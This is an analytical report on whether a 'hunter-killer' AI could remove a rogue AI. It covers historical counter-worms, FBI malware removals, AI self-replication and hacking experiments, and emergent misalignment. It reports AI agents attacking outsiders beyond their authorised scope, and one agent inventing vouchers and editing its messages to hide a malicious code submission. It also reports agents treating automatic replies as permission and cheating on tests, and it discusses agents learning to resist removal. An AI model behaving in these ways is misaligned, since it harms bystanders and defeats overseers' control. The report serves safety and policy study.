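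Welchia, also called Nachi, was a program sent without anyone's permission to remove the Blaster worm. Blaster entered Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had patched in July 2003. It appeared on 11 August and infected more than 100,000 computers in a week. Welchia followed on 18 August. It entered through the same flaw or another one, deleted Blaster's file, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer.

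On an individual computer this could work well. It's much harder to see any effect on the outbreak as a whole, because Blaster was already in decline when Welchia arrived. The number of active infected machines began to fall within eight hours of the first infections, then halved about every 12 hours for four days as owners patched or disconnected their computers. Welchia didn't eliminate Blaster either. Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day two years later, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

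The damage is easier to trace. Welchia looked for new computers to infect by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, and it sent so many that they overloaded the networks it was on. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) quotes Vincent Weafer of the security firm Symantec, who called it an "insidious worm" that was stopping administrators from cleaning up Blaster. Patching the flaw that Blaster used didn't keep Welchia out, because it had another way in.

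The US Navy's antivirus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out, so Welchia had no Blaster to remove there. Welchia got past the same software while the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. Web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) adds that about 5,000 computers were still affected on 21 August, and that technicians had to travel to some small sites because they couldn't send the fix over the network.

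Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* (2003). Poulsen (2003) reported that Welchia had infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Some of the blame Welchia received may have been unfair. The US system for checking visa applicants' names went down for several hours in September, and CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported Welchia at one facility. But the State Department attributed the outage solely to its own security precautions, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

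One of Welchia's controls did work, though slowly. Its author had programmed it to expire in January 2004, and it did, but by then the faulty program had been running for four and a half months. Lewinski (2004), a network operator, wrote that Welchia had made up about half of his incoming traffic flows until it expired, and that traffic then returned to normal.

A new version appeared on 12 February 2004, this time to remove a worm called Mydoom.A. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) noted that Mydoom.A was already programmed to stop spreading that day.

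### Starting late

Nicholas Weaver and Dan Ellis, two specialists in computer worms, thought Welchia's failings were typical. In *White worms don't work* (2006), they doubted that it was even well meant, because it left a back door on the machines it cleaned. They thought the patch it installed was meant to keep rivals out.

Researchers simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. Once it had infected 30, they released an equally fast counter-worm from a single computer to reach machines first and make them immune. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3 per cent of the machines. This is about what we should expect, because two worms that spread at the same speed through the same machines each take a share in proportion to the number they started with, and one out of 31 is roughly 3 per cent. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as the malicious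 one would save only half.

A hunter-killer AI might do better. The simulated counter-worm couldn't take back a machine it had lost, but a hunter would be designed to remove the rogue AI from machines it occupied. A government could also launch the hunter from many servers at once. By the same arithmetic, a hunter spreading from 3,000 servers against a rogue on 30 machines would reach about 99 per cent of the remaining machines first. If the rogue already held 3,000, the hunter would reach only half first. The advantage in computing power that Vermeer hoped for therefore helps most in the first hours, when the authorities are least likely to know what they are facing.

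Taking machines back is also difficult. By 2006, attackers routinely closed the flaw they had used, so a counter-worm needed another flaw that they had missed. Weaver and Ellis preferred patch management, in which owners install a small program that receives updates. A patch management system can contact every machine at once without searching for them, and it touches only machines whose owners have agreed. They admitted that it can't reliably remove malicious software already established on a machine, because such software often disables the update program.

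### Hajime and BrickerBot

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its source code became public on 30 September, which let anyone build a copy. Edwards and Profetis (2016) described a rival program two weeks later and named it Hajime.

Hajime got into many of the same devices as Mirai, then closed four of the network ports that Mirai and similar programs used to get in. It displayed a signed message whose author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Symantec acknowledged that Hajime improved a device's security, but warned that it also left its author a back door and could become a huge attack network if the author's intentions changed.

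That doesn't seem to have happened while researchers were watching. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, followed it from December 2016 into 2018 and found that it had launched no attacks. A typical infection lasted only about five hours, which suggests that devices often restarted, lost Hajime and caught it again. The protection was temporary, and Hajime had to keep breaking in to maintain it. Its author kept adding new ways to break in, including one from a leaked collection of CIA tools. The number of active copies doubled almost immediately after that addition and peaked at about 95,000.

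Hajime also had a list of addresses it would not scan, including those of the US Department of Defense and the US Postal Service. Most of the same addresses were on Mirai's list, so the exclusions were probably meant more to avoid attention than to protect bystanders. Nobody has measured how many Mirai infections Hajime prevented. Blocking the four entrances can also do harm. Internet providers use one of them to manage their customers' routers, so they could have lost a way to send a permanent fix.

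BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, broke into insecure devices and overwrote their storage so that they stopped working, often permanently. Its creator, who used the name Janit0r, called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and said that a device he had destroyed could no longer attack anyone. When he announced his retirement that December, he claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices.

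Nobody has verified that total. Radware's own evidence was 1,895 attempts against a decoy device over four days. But customers of Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider, did lose their connections when their modems failed in April 2017, and Janit0r claimed responsibility. BrickerBot removed devices that Mirai could have infected, but it harmed people who had simply bought a bad modem. A hunter-killer AI under pressure to stop a rogue AI might also destroy bystanders' machines, since that is easier than cleaning them.

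### Removal by court order

The FBI has cleaned private computers with far less disruption. In early 2021 hackers, including a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells on them. A web shell is a small file that lets anyone who knows its location and password control the server from a web browser. Owners removed thousands of these files, but hundreds remained in the United States.

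On 9 April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to delete the web shells without first asking the servers' owners. Agents used each web shell's access to copy it as evidence, then sent the server a command to delete that one file, identified by its exact location. They didn't patch the servers or look for other malicious software. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards.

The warrant relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since December 2016 this rule has let one judge approve remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Before then, investigators might have needed a separate warrant in every district.

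The FBI used the same authority against PlugX, a program for controlling other people's Windows computers and stealing their files. The Justice Department says China paid a hacking group, Mustang Panda, to develop the version the FBI targeted, which also spread through USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address used to send commands to this version. It found that one command would make PlugX delete itself, and the French authorities and Sekoia shared the method with the FBI.

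Agents first tested the command and, according to the Justice Department, confirmed that it worked, didn't affect a computer's legitimate functions and collected none of the owner's content. They obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, they had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, and internet providers were notifying the owners.

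These operations succeeded because the target was known and responded predictably to commands. Every copy of PlugX responded to the command in the same way, so a laboratory test was a good guide to what would happen on infected computers elsewhere. Unlike Welchia, which nobody could recall, the command didn't spread by itself, so agents could have stopped sending it if it had caused trouble.

The FBI also had plenty of time. Microsoft revealed the attacks on Exchange servers on 2 March 2021, 38 days before the warrant. In that time, a rogue AI that doubled its copies every two days, as in the earlier illustration, would increase them about 500,000-fold. A court could act faster in an emergency, but agents would then have less time for the testing that made the removals safe.

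Even PlugX had the equivalent of dormant copies. Sekoia warned that the delete command couldn't reach offline computers or infected USB sticks that weren't plugged in. Anyone who later used one of those sticks could start a new infection.

In a larger operation in August 2023, the FBI and its foreign partners took control of Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware. They redirected its traffic to FBI servers, which sent the infected machines a file that uninstalled the malware. Qakbot couldn't adapt by itself, but its operators were still free to respond, and in December Microsoft saw a new version spreading by email. The operation was still well worth doing because it took hundreds of thousands of computers away from criminals. But a rogue AI would be able to rewrite its own code, so it might return in less than four months.

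Borders also limit this approach. The American warrants covered computers in the United States, and Sekoia let other countries decide what to do about computers in their own territory. It later reported carrying out removals for ten of them. The rogue AI in the opening example had copies in thirty countries. Weaver and Ellis pointed out that a government's approval of a counter-worm doesn't make it legal on a computer abroad, and that a country might regard a counter-worm as an act of war if it did enough damage.

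### Stuxnet

Governments have sometimes released or stored cyberweapons that ended up where they didn't want them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the mildest example. It spread through USB sticks and flaws in Windows, but sabotaged machinery only when it found Siemens controllers connected as its makers expected them to be at the Natanz enrichment plant. Its makers also limited how many computers it could infect from each USB stick and programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

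Stuxnet still escaped, and by the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Accounts of the cause differ. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that American officials blamed a programming error that had let the worm reach an engineer's computer and then the internet. Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, so the worm may have spread from companies that its makers had infected deliberately.

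Almost none of these computers suffered the sabotage Stuxnet was built for. The American oil company Chevron found the worm on its network and said it had done no damage. But the escape exposed the operation, and within weeks of the worm's discovery criminals were using one of the same Windows flaws.

Stuxnet spread too far but stayed within the limits its makers set, so supporters of a hunter-killer AI could fairly cite it as proof that a weapon can do both. It stayed inactive almost everywhere because it recognised its target by a very unusual arrangement of industrial equipment, which hardly any bystander owned. A hunter-killer AI couldn't do the same, because a rogue AI could be running on any ordinary server, and the hunter would have to inspect and perhaps alter thousands of machines.

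### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Somebody stole EternalBlue from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had used the tool to enter Windows computers. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about it after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

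On 12 May WannaCry, a worm that the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that the worm had more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, put the losses at about $4 billion. The British health department estimated the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million, most of it for repairing and upgrading computer systems.

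A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the outbreak within hours. WannaCry checked for a web address that didn't exist and shut itself down if it received an answer. Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it before he knew what that would do. Vermeer worried that a rogue AI might discover the kill switch in a program sent against it, and here one person found such a switch in an unfamiliar program in an afternoon.

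NotPetya did more damage. The American and British governments say Russian military intelligence released it in Ukraine on 27 June through an update to a popular accounting program. It spread using EternalBlue and another leaked NSA tool, and with passwords it collected from infected machines. A company could therefore lose all its computers because it had failed to patch one.

The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion, and its former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed the figure to *Wired*. The victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug company Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The estimate is rough, and nobody can say how much of the loss was due to EternalBlue, since NotPetya also relied heavily on stolen passwords to spread. WannaCry's victims had also had two months to install the patch.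 The NSA's secrecy left the flaw open for years, but poor maintenance was also a major cause of the damage.

Maersk recovered partly by luck. NotPetya had wiped the servers that held the map of Maersk's worldwide network, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected, and the company rebuilt from that copy. A dormant copy of a rogue AI might survive even an extremely aggressive hunter program in the same way, on a machine that happened to be off.

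An enemy can also learn from a cyberweapon by observing an attack that uses it. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from network traffic it captured during an attack. A rogue AI might learn from a hunter's attack in the same way.

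### Targets that could not adapt

Past hunter programs faced weak opponents. Welchia searched for Blaster under one file name, but later versions of Blaster used others. PlugX kept contacting an address that its makers no longer controlled. Neither Blaster nor PlugX could detect an attempt to remove it, let alone respond by moving, changing its name or attacking the hunter. If counter-worms had trouble clearing such targets from the internet, we should expect less of a hunter facing a capable rogue AI. The FBI's successes are very weak evidence of how often that hunter would win.

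The hunter programs were weak as well, so their side effects may also be a poor guide to those of an offensive AI. Every copy of Welchia sent pings of the same size, so network operators could recognise and block them. The Navy contained it within days once Symantec released an update that could identify it. An AI that wrote its own methods, as agents in laboratories have begun to do, might look different on every machine. That would help it against a rogue AI, but also make it much harder for a hospital to keep out or its own makers to track.

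A more intelligent hunter could avoid some of the old mistakes. It might notice that it was slowing a network down, or check what a computer was doing before restarting it. Welchia's author could have prevented most of the disruption by making it search more slowly. But Weaver and Ellis observed that a worm that avoided causing congestion would lose ground to one that didn't, and a hunter-killer AI would face the same tradeoff.

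The court-ordered removals are the better model for the narrower job of disinfection that might follow Gruetzemacher's containment stage, when the authorities have already cut off the rogue AI and can test a command before using it. A rogue AI is unlikely to have a delete command like the one in PlugX. Investigators would still need a reliable way to recognise its files, and permission from an owner or a court to access each machine.

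## Laboratory tests of AI agents that attack and defend

The AI agents that researchers tested in 2026 worked out their own way into a computer, unlike Welchia or the FBI's delete command. A hunter-killer AI would have to stay within its orders as well as reach the machines a rogue AI might occupy, and different tests cover each ability. Agents have become very good at getting in, but they are much less reliable at leaving other people's systems alone.

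### Copying from machine to machine

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each experiment, an agent had to break into a server, copy a complete AI model onto it and start the copy, all without human help. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

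Some models often refused the task, so the table gives success rates with and without refusals. The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. Claude and GPT models aren't, so agents using them copied Qwen's weights instead of their own.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
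| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Refusals held GPT-5.4 back more than lack of skill did. A hunter's makers would train it not to refuse, and a rogue AI trying to spread wouldn't refuse either, so the column that excludes refusals is the better guide to both.

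Breaking in was easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the server in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. A hunter AI could skip the copying by working over the network from its own data centre.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for a copy made by that copy, and 6 per cent for the next. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps. A real rogue AI could keep trying, so its chances would be better. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in a row on rented machines in the United States, Finland and India. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the opening prompt. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often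 one would succeed.

All of Palisade's targets were easy. Each had a single deliberate weakness and no other defences.

### A worm that adapts

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, used a more varied network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave the machines weaknesses that are common in company networks. They released an AI worm on this isolated network 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, it gained high-level access to about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20.

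Spreading from one machine to about 20 in a week means doubling roughly every 1.6 days, if growth is steady. That is close to the two days assumed for a rogue AI in the earlier illustration. The internet would probably be harder to spread through, because the researchers had planted the weaknesses on this network. But the worm used a small open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), and a rogue AI could be far more capable.

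When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their questions to that model. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine therefore wouldn't stop the worm. But a copy on a camera can't plan without a GPU somewhere else. A network's operator could isolate every machine with a GPU without breaking into anything, and the remaining copies should then be unable to plan. This wouldn't work if the worm could reach a GPU outside the network.

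The worm also read security advisories published after its model's training had ended and used them to exploit three new weaknesses. This complicates the case for disclosing software flaws rather than stockpiling them, since an advisory helps a rogue AI as well as the owners who need to install the fix. Disclosure still helps owners who act quickly, but they may have only days to install the fix.

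The experiment probably understates what a malicious worm could do, because the researchers deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding. They have also withheld parts of the design for safety, which makes their results harder for others to check.

They suggest that the same design could find and patch weaknesses. An owner could run it on their own network before a hostile AI arrived. If someone else ran it there without the owner's permission, it would be a more capable Welchia. But a program that can patch weaknesses can't necessarily remove an AI that is already inside and resisting.

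### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

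AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

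GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, breaking into 10,000 similar networks would cost less than $1.7 million. If these results carried over to real networks, a government could easily afford the break-ins.

These results may not carry over well to hunting a rogue AI. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. An error in the network's router also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Most importantly, the range had automatic security software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable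 security operations team". A capable rogue AI would watch the machines it controlled at least as closely as such a team would.

The goal was also simpler than precise removal, which Slayton's argument suggests would be expensive. The models only had to obtain an administrator's credentials, which would give them control of the research part of the network.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a flaw in a common browser and turned it into a working attack. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so the attack wouldn't have been enough against a browser with ordinary settings.

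### Staying in scope in a simulation

An agent's scope is the set of targets and actions that its operators have authorised. AISI researchers tested whether OpenAI's models would stay within their scope (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Each model received a difficult hacking exercise that named the parts of a network it was allowed to attack. It usually also received notes saying that many attempts had already failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Another AI, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the network's replies, so nothing the models did could affect a real system.

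The researchers were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. In 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra tried, without being asked, to put malicious code into an outsider's open-source project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports lower rates for the older models, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended before the model had finished its attempt, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

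AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block hacking before it starts. They would probably have made much of this behaviour impossible. But a hunter couldn't use filters that block all hacking, because it has to hack to do its work. Its makers would need a filter that could distinguish authorised break-ins from unauthorised ones on unfamiliar machines.

Clearer orders greatly reduced attacks on outsiders. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. That is about 8 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 20 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, 1,000 hunters in similar situations would launch about 30 attacks on outsiders.

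Those situations could be common. Often a hunter's approved methods would fail and the easiest way to its target would be through somebody else's computer. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified attacking in such cases by reasoning that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route remained. It occasionally attacked a target even after concluding that the target was out of scope.

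GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs in those ten scenarios, which the older models never did. Every question received the same automatic reply, which told the model to use its best judgement. The model treated that reply as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. Asking for permission would be a valuable habit in a hunter if somebody were there to answer, but an ECHOTRIBBLE agent might get no better reply, because it is meant to contact its operators as little as possible.

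GPT-6 Astra may have behaved worse because it suspected that the targets weren't real. This suspicion often appeared in its reasoning, sometimes as the justification for an attack. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its reasons for suspicion were wrong. In one case it dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when the fingerprint actually had the correct 64. A model that wrongly concludes that its targets are fake would be just as dangerous in the field.

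### Staying in scope on the live internet

The simulation was partly based on a real incident at AISI two months earlier. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

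In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It also wasn't set up to monitor the exercise as it ran. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't tell the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't finish without going beyond the intended task. But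 agents also left their scope in runs that they could have solved properly.

Simon Willison, a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the models had open internet access and no classifiers. He has a point, and the results are little evidence of how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use. They are more relevant to a hunter, which would need both internet access and the freedom to hack.

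A hunter would also be harder to stop. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the earliest unsanctioned actions, and then shut down every run within about an hour. It could do this because the agents were running on AISI's own machines, whereas a hunter's copies would be running elsewhere.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed these instructions. Thousands of copies of a hunter might share methods in the same way, so if one copy decided to leave its scope, it could lead others to do the same.

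These were general-purpose models, and a government might train a hunter specifically to respect its scope. But the problem extends beyond these two exercises. A week before the incident came to light, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra was also better at hacking than its predecessors but strayed from its scope more often, so a more capable hunter would not necessarily be more obedient.

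### Contests in automatic repair

Automatic defence has a longer record in public contests. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems received the same unfamiliar programs. Without human help, each had to find the flaws deliberately placed in them, repair its own copies and show that it could exploit its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million.

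The organisers ran each attack against the rival's copy of the program and recorded the result, so the systems never entered one another's computers. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest. No system could take over or delete another, so the contest didn't test removal. But the scoring did account for the harm a repair can do, which Welchia ignored. Owners lost points if a repair slowed or broke a program, so it was sometimes better to leave a flaw alone. A hunter cleaning a hospital's computers would face a similar choice, with much more at stake.

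In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The systems faced no attackers and had permission to inspect the source code. The results are therefore good evidence for using AI to patch software before an attack, but they provide little evidence about fighting a hostile AI on a computer that the hostile AI controls.

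*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that agents built to attack act more independently than agents built to defend, which often need a person's approval. A hunter would need both an attacker's independence and a defender's care not to damage the machine, but the two kinds of agent have largely been developed separately.

### When attackers and defenders meet

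The experiment closest to a fight between AI agents is in *Synthetic APTs*, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026). They put an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same simulated network in 20 runs of about six hours each. The defender started 30 minutes early to strengthen the network. It then watched for intruders and could block their connections, lock accounts and isolate services. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

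The attacker won all ten contests on a company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. On a military network, all ten contests ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Using a different defending model did not change this pattern.

The military results are less impressive for the defenders than they look. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to capture a military network of this kind, compared with 4 hours for a company network. In these tests, the attackers had only five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of new things to try and were repeating the same scans. But without an undefended run of the same length on that network, it's hard to tell how much of the result was due to the defender and how much to the network's layout.

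In 8 of the 10 contests on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's security software and used it to control other machines, though nothing in its instructions suggested this. The software was useful because it already had access to computers across the network. If a government built an AI to hunt a rogue AI, the hunter's tools would be useful to the rogue AI for the same reason.

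The attacker's ten victories on the company network are limited evidence that a hunter could defeat a rogue AI. A hunter would also be attacking, but the defender in this experiment was guarding its owner's network, not its own survival. It had no reason to hide copies of itself, and it presumably had to keep the company's services running, whereas a rogue AI could shut down anything. The researchers measured how many machines the attacker captured, how closely it imitated known hacking groups and how quickly the defender noticed it, but not whether either agent could permanently remove the other.

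### The missing test

There appears to be no published test in which one AI agent tried to remove another that was trying to survive. The central claim for a hunter-killer AI, that it could remove a resisting rogue AI from the machines the rogue controls, is therefore publicly untested. Secret trials may exist, but outsiders can't evaluate their results.

Researchers could now build such a test from existing parts. They could release an adaptive worm on an isolated network, instruct it to keep itself running, and send in a hunter two days later. Some hunters would need a person's approval for each break-in, some would have a list of forbidden machines, and others would have no restrictions. In other runs, technicians would wipe and reinstall the machines without any hunter. The researchers would count surviving copies, broken services and attacks on machines outside the hunter's scope. This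 would be the first real measurement of Vermeer's tradeoff between strength and control.

In a small network, it would still be hard to detect that a hunter misses a few copies. Suppose a hunter misses 1 per cent of copies at random and the rogue has 20, about as many as the worm averaged in a week. The hunter would clear all of them in about 82 per cent of runs, so most runs would not reveal the problem. Testers would need about 15 perfect runs in a row, or 300 copies removed without a miss, to be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below 1 per cent. In the earlier illustration, missing 1 per cent was enough for the rogue to return to full strength in 13 days.

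## Whether building offensive AI undermines safety work

Even an offensive AI that succeeded in every laboratory trial might not be worth building if making it damaged the work that keeps other AI systems safe. Opponents fear that training a model to attack would make it behave worse in general, and that a good attacker needs the habits safety training tries to remove. They also expect governments that want weapons to push AI developers to work in secret and drop their limits. Supporters reply that defenders need offensive AI to prepare for AI attacks.

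### When narrow training spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, giving the finished models further training on a small set of about 6,000 examples. Each example paired a programming request with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention.

The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that they also began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and express hostile views on unrelated subjects. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers before the training, but afterwards it gave them about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6 per cent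 of the time to a broader set.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. The effect also almost disappeared when the answers contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that providing insecure code on request is helpful, but only a malicious assistant would hide a flaw from someone who trusted it, so the model learned to behave like one.

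Other researchers have produced the effect with quite different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56 to 46 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists further cases, including some that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) and some in which the data looked harmless. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that models misaligned by different data develop a similar internal representation of misalignment. One proposed reason is that general misalignment is a more stable solution than bad behaviour confined to one task, and fits the training data better.

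The percentages are hard to compare because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, they depend on the data, the model, the judge that scores the answers and the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering, and the resulting bad answers are easy to mistake for malice. The standard questions only test what a model writes in conversation, and a model that praises tyranny in a chat won't necessarily sabotage a task.

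It's unclear whether training a hunter-killer AI would also make it broadly misaligned. In one respect its training would resemble the security class, because its operators would ask for a break-in and the agent would provide one. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that permission also matters in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more broadly misaligned, but much less so if their instructions had said that cheating was acceptable. However, a hunter would also practise breaking into computers whose owners hadn't agreed to it, and perhaps deceiving those owners. The experiments don't show whether a model would generalise from the operators' permission or from the harm to the owners. A test on a model trained for offensive security would be far more informative, but none seems to have been published.

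If offensive training did make an AI misaligned, its developers might wrongly think they had fixed it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 of these examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when its instructions mentioned coding, which made the test resemble the insecure-code training, it sometimes gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

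This would be a particular problem for a hunter, because it would work in the situations most like its training. It might behave badly on a hospital's server even if it behaved well in every interview. Its makers would have to test it during realistic break-ins, which is more expensive than asking it questions.

A government could avoid training on attack data by starting with a general-purpose model, like those that completed AISI's hardest cyber range, but it might still have to train the model not to refuse orders to attack.

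### Teaching an agent to hide

Safety training aims to produce an agent that reports what it has done, asks before taking risky steps and lets people stop it. But an AI built to hunt a rogue AI has to hide from it, survive the rogue's attempts to delete it and often act before anyone can approve. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to contact even their own operators as little as possible.

In principle a hunter could deceive the rogue and still be open with its operators, much as an undercover police officer lies to a gang but not to a supervisor. But it is hard to teach a model the difference. Suppose trainers reward a hunter for every hour it survives on a machine while another program tries to remove it. The hunter might learn to resist only the rogue, or it might learn to resist removal by anybody, and both earn the same reward as long as nobody else tries to remove it. To teach the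 hunter to resist only the rogue, the trainers would need many exercises in which the operators ordered it to stop and it lost points for carrying on.

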